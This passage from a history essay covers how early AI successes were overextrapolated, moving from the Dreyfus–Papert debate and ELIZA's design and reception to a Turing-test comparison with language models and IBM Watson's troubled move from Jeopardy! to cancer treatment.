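Simon based his forecasts on more than the programs' record. He and Newell believed that brains and computers, however different in construction, both produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to rules. If that is true, proving a theorem and composing a quartet differ in complexity but not in kind, and extending the same methods should be enough to achieve both. Dreyfus thought this reasoning was circular because the researchers excused the programs' failures on the assumption that thinking is rule-based symbol manipulation, then cited the programs as evidence for that assumption.

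### The fallacy according to Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus

Dreyfus credited the term "first-step fallacy" to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had watched the same rise and fall in machine translation. Although the term implies that a first step was taken, Bar-Hillel sometimes doubted even that, as in his comments on McCarthy's proposal about common sense, which *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012) reproduces. He had little quarrel with the general program, but his doubt came from the gap between it and McCarthy's worked example, which seemed enormous to him.

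In 1965, Dreyfus argued that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had early success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns, while pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Two leading researchers had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the moon.

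The joke assumes a gap that climbing cannot cross, and Dreyfus explained what he thought it was. He quoted a chess player who noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended and then worked out how to attack it. Dreyfus called working out the attack "counting out", which computers could do. But he thought the player had found the rook by "zeroing in", meaning that a vague awareness of the whole board drew him to it without his checking the pieces one by one. A program that can only count out soon has too many sequences to check, because with about 30 legal moves in a position, there are 900 sequences of two moves, 810,000 of four and 729 million of six.

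Dreyfus attributed early successes to tasks where counting out is enough. He expected computers to do well at rote associations and at simple formal systems such as elementary logic. But he thought that complex formal systems such as chess, and everyday activities such as using language, needed forms of human thinking that no digital computer could have. Significant progress on those, he thought, would require an entirely different sort of machine. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

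That conclusion needs much more support than the first-step fallacy provides. A man halfway up a tree can't assume that he is on the way to the moon, but it doesn't follow that he is near the top of the tree. Dreyfus relied on his account of human thinking and on the lack of recent progress to decide where the boundary lay.

Dreyfus was still making the argument in 2012. Mitchell quotes his definition from that time, which describes the fallacy as the claim that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" with artificial intelligence at its end, so that any improvement counts as progress. His version of the old joke, in which a monkey climbs the tree, came from his brother Stuart, an engineer. Mitchell applies the idea to later systems that their makers or admirers called first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue.

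### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, answered Dreyfus at length and with some venom in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that scientists are not deluding themselves when they treat success in a limited area as a sign of how to proceed. He accused Dreyfus of the opposite mistake, concluding from one algorithm's failure that the problem had no solution.

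Papert distinguished four barriers that can stop a project:

- A Turing barrier is absolute, because no finite machine can do the task.
- A theory barrier exists when nobody yet knows how to do it.
- An economic barrier exists when the work would cost too much.
- A people barrier exists when too few capable researchers are available.

A program that plays bad chess might have run into any of these, or it might contain bugs. Papert complained that Dreyfus assumed the first explanation without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Dreyfus had also been discouraged that a robot at the institute took minutes to pick up a block. The delay came from a slow electronic eye, which the experimenters had chosen because it was easy to reprogram. They cut the time by a factor of ten while his article was in press.

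Papert's most famous evidence against Dreyfus was a chess game. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. His sentence was in the present tense, but he had used it as evidence that programs were near the limit of what they could do. Greenblatt's program passed that supposed limit within a few years, which counts against that inference.

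The memo is less convincing as a defense of everyone Dreyfus accused of exaggerating. Papert showed that Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener unfairly. Wiener had said in 1959 that chess machines would make the textbook moves up to some point in the middle game. Dreyfus left out the next sentence, where Wiener added that when they go wrong they "will go very wrong". But Papert also documented a real case of exaggeration.

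In 1956 Marvin Minsky tried out by hand some rules for a geometry program that no one had written yet. The rules led to a neat proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB. Side AB equals side AC and the angle at A is common to both, so the two triangles match and the angle at B equals the angle at C. As people repeated the story, they described Minsky's rules as a program, and then said that a computer had invented the proof. The cybernetician Ross Ashby eventually credited the proof to a real program by Herbert Gelernter and wrote that it settled forever whether a machine can produce something new. Gelernter's papers did not mention the theorem. Dreyfus mocked Ashby and pointed out that the proof dates from about 300 AD, but he repeated the mistake of crediting it to Gelernter's program.

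Papert argued that early work should not be judged by its performance and, like Leon Dostert in 1954, used the Wright brothers as his example. Their first flight lasted twelve seconds, and he thought their real contribution was an aircraft unstable enough for a pilot to control. The comparison is no better as evidence than the man in the tree, because people choose the Wright brothers for a project they expect to succeed and the tree for one they expect to fail, and the listener already knows how both stories ended.

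A year after the memo, Papert came close to the error he had described. The perceptron, a simple learning machine loosely modeled on the brain, had produced its own early success and wild forecasts. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that versions with one layer could not compute certain functions without impractically large resources. They added an "intuitive judgment" that extending the design to more layers would be sterile, though they called the question an important one for research. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that almost everyone in the field considered the matter settled and that the inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, lost his funding. Researchers relied too little on the method because a simple version had failed. Networks with many layers are now the basis of the language models that translate better than the hand-written rules ever did.

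Dreyfus and his opponents both proved partly right. In chess, the first step was on the right path. Deep Blue still searched through sequences of moves, at about 200 million positions a second, and Papert had been right to ask about capacity. In language, the early methods did not scale. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) fairly described the attempt to build general intelligence from facts and rules as a dead end, though he conceded that nobody had proved it impossible. But the neural networks that replaced those rules run on digital computers, which he had ruled out in 1965.

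### How much an early success should count

Dreyfus was right that an early success does not prove a method will solve the whole problem. It can still be evidence, but the evidence is weaker if a method that will fail later could easily have passed the same test. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, states this relationship exactly.

The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that, before any test, the probability that a method scales to the whole problem is 0.2. A method that does scale will pass a test with probability 0.99. Now suppose its builders choose the test, and choose it so carefully that a method that does not scale would still pass with probability 0.95. After a pass, the probability that the method scales is:

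(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.198 / 0.958 ≈ 0.21

Out of 1,000 such methods, 200 would scale and 198 of those would pass the demonstration, but so would 760 of the 800 that would not scale. Passing therefore raises the probability that a method would scale only from 20% to about 21%.

If someone instead draws the test at random from the whole problem, a method that does not scale might pass with probability of only 0.3. The same result then means much more:

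(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.198 / 0.438 ≈ 0.45

The audience sees a machine succeed in both cases and can't tell from the performance which kind of test it was. Repeating hand-picked demonstrations helps little. Even if ten of them were independent, passing them all would raise 0.2 only to about 0.27, which is less than a single random test achieves.

The same formula applies to Papert's point about failure. With these numbers, failing the random test would lower the probability from 0.2 to less than 0.01. But that assumes a sound method almost never fails, which was untrue of the buggy programs of 1960. If a sound method had only a 0.4 probability of passing, a failure would lower 0.2 to about 0.18, so a child's victory over an unfinished chess program was weak evidence about chess programs in general.

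Newell, Shaw and Simon tested the Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems of the chapter, in the book's order, and reported its 14 failures, whereas the Georgetown group had picked favorable sentences. This was a fair test of whether the program could handle elementary logic. But Simon's forecasts extended to chess, music and psychology, and for those purposes the whole chapter was a hand-picked example.

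Dreyfus pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the theorems used to test the Logic Theorist in less than five minutes. Wang's program did not use heuristics, the rules of thumb for guiding a search that Newell and Simon thought were central to human problem solving. Since a method with no prospect of leading to the rest of human thought could do better on the test, the Logic Theorist's score gave little support to the idea that heuristics would lead there.

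To test a program on randomly chosen tasks, researchers need some way to list all the tasks the problem includes. The theorems in a chapter are already listed, and testers of a translation program can sample published text. Nobody had a list of everything to which the human mind has been applied, so no single result in 1957 could have strongly supported Simon's broadest forecast. The closest substitute would have been to let people outside the project choose the tasks, and to publish every result.

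## ELIZA and users who knew it was only a program

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that printed a reply to any English sentence a user typed. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. The Georgetown group had picked the sentences for its translation demonstration, but ELIZA's users chose their own, so the program seemed to pass a more open test.

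### How the program produced a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described the ELIZA program in enough detail for others to copy it. The program itself only rearranged text. A separate script supplied the keywords and rules for a particular kind of conversation. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking.

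The program read a sentence from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50. The program based its reply on the highest-ranking keyword it found. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. A reply based on "I" might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher, so the program replied "Who in particular are you thinking of". He reasoned that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind.

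Each keyword came with decomposition rules, which split the sentence into numbered parts, and reassembly rules, which built a reply from those parts. Weizenbaum took the sentence "You are very helpful" through them:

1. During the scan, the program replaces "you" with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". The only keyword is "you".
2. The first decomposition rule for "you" requires the words "I remind you of". They are missing, so the program tries the next rule.
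3. This rule requires "I are", with any number of words on either side. It matches, and the four parts are an empty space, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. The first reassembly rule consists of "What makes you think I am" and part four, so the program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

When another sentence matched the same pattern, a counter moved the program on to the second of four reassembly rules, producing variety that looks like attention. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types that the program is not very aggressive, and it prints "What makes you think I am not very aggressive". Two sentences later she types that it is afraid of her, and it prints "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you".

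When a sentence contained no keyword, the program usually printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", but it could instead return to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworked copy of that sentence for later. Early in the sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come. Near the end she types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. The program could have printed the same question after any word that was not on its keyword list, though a reader might take it for a therapist's insight.

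ELIZA's original code was missing for more than 50 years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found it in Weizenbaum's archives and ran it on an emulator, where it reproduced the published conversation almost exactly. How ELIZA worked is therefore much better documented than how people reacted to it.

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users supplied the knowledge that the program lacked in the same way. They could type anything, but the psychiatrist's role hid most of the failures, so a program with no understanding could do well. The hand-picked sentences of 1954 had helped a program in a similar way, but Weizenbaum explained his choice in his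 paper. He wrote that he was publishing the program's workings to make its "magic" crumble away.

### Automated therapy and private conversations

Weizenbaum later said the reactions to ELIZA had shocked him. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), lists three: therapists suggested automated therapy, users wanted private conversations with the program, and people believed it had solved the problem of understanding natural language.

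*A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed such a method in a psychiatric journal in February 1966. It came out a month after Weizenbaum's paper, so Colby had not got the idea by reading about ELIZA. Kenneth Colby was the psychiatrist who had defended the computer program as "our current hammer", and his group wrote programs meant to help patients. The next year he argued that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was already dehumanizing, and that computers might offer a way to treat them as individuals again.

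These therapists extrapolated from conversation to treatment, but they did not think the program was finished. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* quotes a group of psychologists who wrote soon after ELIZA appeared that "further work must be done" before the program would be ready. They were too optimistic if such a program does not help patients, but nobody tested ELIZA in a clinic.

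Most of the evidence that users confided in ELIZA comes from Weizenbaum's recollections. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him as startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. His best-known example was his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months, so he thought she "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Her own account does not survive, and the story has changed in retelling. In a version that Seton Hill University reproduces, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of every conversation.

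If the story is true, the secretary knew what a program was and still treated ELIZA as a confidant. But her wish for privacy is weak evidence of what she believed about it. ELIZA typed its replies on paper, and Berry cites a suggestion that users may have experienced a session as something like writing a diary. People hide their diaries without thinking the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam similarly objected in a 2019 interview that her father had seen stupidity in a person who needed somewhere to put her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse the program.

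The tendency to see understanding in a program's output became known as the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. The effect can lead to overreliance but is distinct from it. DOCTOR mostly printed questions, which are neither right nor wrong, so a user who mistook them for sympathy misunderstood the program but did not rely on a wrong answer.

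Weizenbaum reported at the time, in his 1966 paper, that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many there were or how he had tried to convince them. They are also poor examples of people overlooking what they knew about a computer, because they thought they were typing to a human. Neither this report nor the story of the secretary measures how common the reaction was, unlike later experiments that warned people about a machine's errors before giving them its advice.

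### The belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding

Anyone who thought ELIZA was a general solution to language understanding had generalized to all human language from one kind of conversation, which Weizenbaum had chosen because it needed almost no knowledge. Of the three reactions to the program, this is the purest example of extrapolation, but also the worst documented. The main evidence that people held this belief is Weizenbaum's recollection ten years later, and he was not a neutral witness, since he was complaining that others had misread his work.

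Still, it is easy to see how even someone who knew about computers could have formed the belief. Other programs that handled English at the time worked in one narrow area. STUDENT, for example, solved algebra word problems, and its knowledge of algebra was tied to the structure of the program. Changing ELIZA's script, by contrast, changed its subject. Weizenbaum wrote that the program was not even restricted to a particular language, and that people had already written scripts in Welsh and German. A hopeful reader could take this to mean that the program could understand anything, given enough scripts.

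Only ELIZA's machinery for matching patterns was general. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule applies to any ending, whatever it means, so it gives a sensible reply to "I am unhappy" and a silly one to "I am the eldest child". ELIZA could take part in conversations on many subjects because its rules required little knowledge of any of them, so its range was a poor reason to expect it to master those subjects.

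Weizenbaum was not trying to solve the general problem. He would have liked a program that learned from its users by asking them questions, but he later told the historian Daniel Crevier that he knew he couldn't manage that in a few weeks. Instead, he said, "I took all my tricks, put them in a bundle".

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum also wrote that the program itself limited what ELIZA could understand, so no script could remove those limits. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what someone said, and that keeping a conversation going proved little. If a man says he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener might infer that he is divorced or widowed, or perhaps confused. ELIZA discarded nearly everything a user typed, so it could not connect the two remarks. Weizenbaum added that one of the program's main objectives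 so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A useful successor would have to reveal what it had misunderstood so that people could correct it.

Weizenbaum (1967) went further in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, arguing that absolute understanding is impossible for humans as well as machines, and that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. On this view, no program, including ELIZA, could be a general solution to the problem of understanding language.

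The limits, the rules and the full DOCTOR script were all in print, so a person who had read these papers and still believed in the general solution would fit the claim very well. But many people used the program without reading the papers. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read in a conversation, and that the program's fame obscured this purpose after it "escaped" from his laboratory. According to Berry, the programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a version from the published description without seeing the original code. A magazine printed Shrager's own version in 1977, and it was short enough for people to type into a home computer. Someone who had used only a copy might never have learned the program's limits, and would have overestimated it out of ignorance.

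Weizenbaum also gave ignorance as the explanation. He wrote in his book that most people do not understand computers "to even the slightest degree", and so can explain a computer's feats only by analogy with their own ability to think. When a person responds aptly to a remark about someone's mother, they have normally understood it, and the observer assumes the same of the program. This plausibly explains why the public extrapolates. It does not explain why a computer scientist who knew how the rules worked would make the same mistake, and the claim is that scientists do.

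### The argument of 1976 and the replies

Weizenbaum worried about overreliance from the start. In 1966 he observed that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that the person responsible had to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and he saw "a certain danger" in that. But by 1976, his main argument no longer depended on computers being less capable than they seemed.

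Weizenbaum set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because it would have to learn about the world through experiences unlike a human being's. He accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric judgments, and might even get some right, but he thought they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their decisions on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept.

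John McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it moralistic and incoherent. He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position unclear. McCarthy agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, but he saw no objection to therapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that patients of a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of humanity would do too much harm to human culture. He presented this as a belief that others could understand and still reject.

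McCarthy also took the book to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans, and that researchers should give up on a problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum denied making either claim and pointed to a passage in which he had called it wrong to argue solely from "our present ignorance" that computers could never do something. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made roughly that mistake about machine translation in 1960.

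The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was more sympathetic. Lederberg (1976) agreed that people had overestimated computers, and called the 1950s forecasts about translation and chess "simply wrong". The forecasters had new tools, he wrote, but no real insight into the structure of the tasks. He thought many well-informed people in the field had since become more critical, though less so than Weizenbaum. He also accepted that human compassion and judgment depend on a lifetime of being human, and he wanted people to keep responsibility for moral decisions. But he considered the rest of Weizenbaum's case against machine creativity mainly a statement of faith, and he doubted that anyone could say so confidently which inventions were dangerous. For example, machines that interpreted speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from transcription.

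Lederberg suggested that people treat a complex program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", rather than trust it because its designers were clever. If a computer therapist passed such a test and did as well as the best psychiatrists, patients who used it would not be overrelying on it, and McCarthy would have no complaint. Weizenbaum would still object, so his case against machine therapy is a moral one. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, also read the entire book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

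Other parts of the book do concern overreliance. Weizenbaum wrote that society had come to depend on systems meant to help people make decisions, and that these systems had become indispensable after their users could no longer understand them. He had warned in 1972 that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. That warning applies to both disputes. People will go on using wrong answers if they have no way to challenge them, and a defendant might reasonably want a human to answer for a verdict even if it is right.

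### ELIZA against language models

In 1962, before he wrote ELIZA, Weizenbaum proposed a measure of success for programs that merely appear intelligent: the percentage of observers they fool, multiplied by how long the observers take to catch on. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since measured the percentage for ELIZA and several large language models. Their test, first reported in 2025, used the three-party form that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyses 1,023 five-minute games with 284 participants, and 396 further fifteen-minute games. In some games, Jones and Bergen instructed the language model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses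 slang.

The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human. A judge who guessed at random would do so half the time.

| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
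| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Most judges recognised ELIZA as the machine, but it did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program that had only a brief instruction to seem human. The result is a poor measure of how much understanding people saw in ELIZA, since many who judged it human did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One thought the witness was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. Weizenbaum's subjects, by contrast, had presumably believed in ELIZA because it seemed to listen.

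The judges also did not know which witness was the program, so the test does not measure what worried Weizenbaum about his secretary, who knew that ELIZA was one. But the test is relevant to whether general knowledge of machines protects people, because judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at picking out the human.

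## IBM Watson, from a quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM built a computer called Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Unlike ELIZA, which mostly asked questions, Watson gave answers that anyone could check. On 14 January 2011, it beat two of the show's champions at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown, New York. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that the win followed almost four years of intensive work. About 15 million people watched the match, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. Within a few years, IBM was selling hospitals a product called Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients.

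### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* contestants compete to answer each clue first, and a wrong answer costs them money. A good player therefore has to judge, within a few seconds, how likely an answer is to be right. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how the computer did this. One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974":

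1. Watson analyses the clue to work out what it asks for, in this case a man who received a pardon.
2. It searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and books, and extracts several hundred candidate answers, including Nixon and Ford. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. If it was missing, Watson could not answer correctly.
3. A quick filter reduces the list to about 100.
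4. Watson searches again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. One passage it finds is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974".
5. More than 50 scoring programs rate the evidence. Those that match words rate Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage, and rates Nixon higher because he is the one who received the pardon.
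6. Watson merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", combines the scores and estimates how likely the best answer is to be correct. It uses this estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer.

IBM's researchers used a learning program to set how much each score should count, rather than deciding by hand. They ran Watson on old questions with known answers to give the program results to learn from.

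The quiz was a much fairer test than the Georgetown demonstration of 1954. IBM and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound, or that needed spoken instructions, but the researchers measured progress on thousands of other clues that Watson had not seen. By 2010 it could attempt 70 per cent of them and get about 85 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings, one of the two champions it later beat, had answered 62 per cent of the clues during his record run of 74 wins and got 92 per cent of those right. An earlier IBM question-answering system got only 13 per cent of clues right after four weeks of adaptation.

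Several features of the quiz made this possible. The answer to most clues was a fact that someone had written down, so a search could find it. Each clue had an accepted answer, and the players learned at once whether they had given it. Years of past episodes supplied clues for training and testing. Watson could also stay silent when its confidence was low.

The researchers also had some evidence that their method would work elsewhere. They tried it on questions from a research competition, which were simpler in form than the quiz clues. In 2010, Watson's software got 51 per cent right without any changes and 67 per cent after the researchers added suitable components and retrained it on the competition's own questions. This suggested that the method could work on other factual questions, provided that someone had a supply of them with known answers. Ferrucci and his colleagues wrote that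 they had begun adapting the software to medicine, but cautioned that the quiz did not cover every aspect of question answering.

### Why choosing a treatment is different

Nobody can check a cancer treatment plan against a list of correct answers. A patient usually receives one plan at a time, the result may take years to appear, and doctors never learn how the same patient would have done on another plan. In Simon's terms, the problem lacks a definite test for a proposed solution.

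In 2017 the medical news site STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others for an investigation that Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Its reporters watched three specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The group considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Although one doctor pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, the group still had to give Watson an answer.

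Medical records are also harder to read than quiz clues. Lynda Chin, who led a Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said her team spent countless hours dealing with the records' acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Even with perfect records, she thought, one hospital would have too few patients to show which groups respond to which treatment, and she called ten thousand people with lung cancer "still not a very big number".

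### Promises and expectations

The day after the broadcast, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in the "rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia". In *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, Lohr (2021) reports that Ferrucci had warned his business colleagues to be careful what they promised. He told them that Watson was engineered to predict answers in a trivia game and might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. They listened politely but did little about it. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but recalled being told that he didn't understand.

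These executives fit the claim fairly well, because they extrapolated after experts had told them the machine's limits. But they also had a commercial reason to be optimistic. Customers were asking for their own Watson, and IBM had little to sell them. Company insiders told Lohr that most top managers had backgrounds in sales and services, and that people with more technical experience might have understood the limits better.

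Doctors made the same inference from the quiz show. Oncologists at the University of North Carolina had seen Watson play and "assumed it was an answer machine", Lohr writes. Norman Sharpless, who headed the cancer center there, said they had expected the work to be easy and that the two sides "talked past each other for about a year". This is one of the clearest examples of scientists extrapolating from a narrow success, though they were experts in cancer rather than computing, and there is no sign that Ferrucci's warning had reached them.

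The doctors also didn't mistake Watson's first results for a finished solution. Once the difficulties became clear, they and IBM's engineers narrowed its task to searching thousands of papers for gene mutations that matched a patient's. It sometimes found treatments the doctors might have missed. IBM discontinued the resulting product in 2020 because it was not useful or flexible enough to sell well.

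### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson's project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to read patients' records and the medical literature and then recommend treatments. In February 2017 the University of Texas System published an audit of it. The project had cost about $62 million, of which $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consultants PwC. According to passages quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, nobody was using the system in clinical care by September 2016 or had piloted it outside the hospital. The hospital had switched to a new electronic records system, and nobody had updated the adviser to work with it.

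The auditors were mainly concerned with how the hospital bought the system. Engadget (2017) reported that Chin had apparently not obtained approval from the IT department. IBM replied, fairly, that the audit had assessed procurement and not whether the adviser worked. It added that Watson had "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support". In another statement, quoted by the trade magazine MM+M, IBM gave 90 per cent as the rate at which the adviser agreed with experts. If both statements refer to the same result, IBM was treating agreement with experts as accuracy.

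The hospital spent far too much because it expected Watson to succeed, but it did not hand decisions over to Watson. Its agreement with IBM stated that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", and prohibited doctors from using it to treat patients except in tests. In 2015, one doctor called Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history "amazing", and he may have been right about that task.

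### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology separately, with Memorial Sloan Kettering. The product sorted treatments into three groups: recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering told the system which treatments to recommend for which kinds of patients. It applied their preferences to new cases and did not learn from whether earlier patients had lived or died. It also searched the literature and showed articles related to its advice, but the articles did not determine the advice.

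Some of the hospitals' staff thought otherwise. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida said he told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, who ran a group of hospitals in New Jersey, believed Watson held data on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. IBM had encouraged such beliefs. The head of its health division said that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias from Memorial Sloan Kettering's role, though IBM later said she had been speaking of Watson in general.

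A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) revealed more about the training, using slides from two presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave in mid-2017. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Memorial Sloan Kettering answered that real records go out of date as treatments improve, and that invented cases could cover more options. These are good reasons to include some invented cases, but they do not show that a few hundred were enough.

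Norden's slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that this case came from a test and that no real patient had received the advice. The slides did not mention harm to any patient.

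### Agreement as a substitute for results

Most published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, or how often its advice matched the decisions of a group of doctors. The best-known study took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India, where a panel of cancer specialists, called a tumor board, met weekly to discuss difficult cases. HMP Global Learning Network reported the first results, from 638 breast cancer cases. Watson's advice matched the board's decisions in 574 of them, or 90 per cent. Agreement was 80 per cent for cancer that had not spread and 45 per cent for cancer that had. Both rates are below the overall 90 per cent, so they presumably used a stricter definition of agreement.

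The definition makes a large difference. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies from India, China and South Korea, with between 30 and 656 patients each and 2,463 in total. Watson agreed with the doctors in about 82 per cent of cases if a treatment that it listed "for consideration" counted as a match, but in only 53 per cent if the treatment had to be one it recommended. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown:

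| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55% |
| For consideration | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 10% |
| Not available in Watson | 110 | 6% |

Even perfect agreement with a panel would not show whether patients do better. Suppose a panel chooses the best treatment for 70 patients out of 100, and Watson agrees with the panel about 90 of them. Watson has chosen the best treatment for only 60 patients if the panel is right about all ten disputed patients, but for 80 if Watson is right about all ten. A concordance study would report 90 per cent agreement in both cases.

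Changing treatments can benefit patients only in cases where Watson and the doctors disagree, which a concordance study counts as failures. If Watson always agreed with the doctors, it might save them work, but it would not change anybody's treatment. A Dutch company helping to introduce Watson told STAT that this was why it had no interest in concordance. It wanted to know whether the system would "challenge us in our thinking".

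Concordance is therefore a partial result. It is also much easier to obtain than survival figures, so a reader could easily take a high rate of agreement as a sign of good treatment, an error known as attribute substitution. Norden knew that agreement was not proof of good treatment. In his slides, he described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, the Manipal study by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, lists him as one of several co-authors employed by IBM. When STAT asked him in 2017 whether IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, he replied that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes.

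The comparison with parachutes fails because doctors already had ways to choose treatments, and some doctors were very good at it. Whether Watson improved on their choices is not as obvious as whether a parachute helps.

S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, had a better defense. For every case his tumor board discussed, it had no time for five others. If Watson could reproduce the board's decisions in seconds, those five patients might get advice close to what the board would have given. Agreement with the board is a sensible measure for this purpose, but it fell in the more complicated cases, where a patient would have the most to gain from a second opinion.

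### Marketing and reliance

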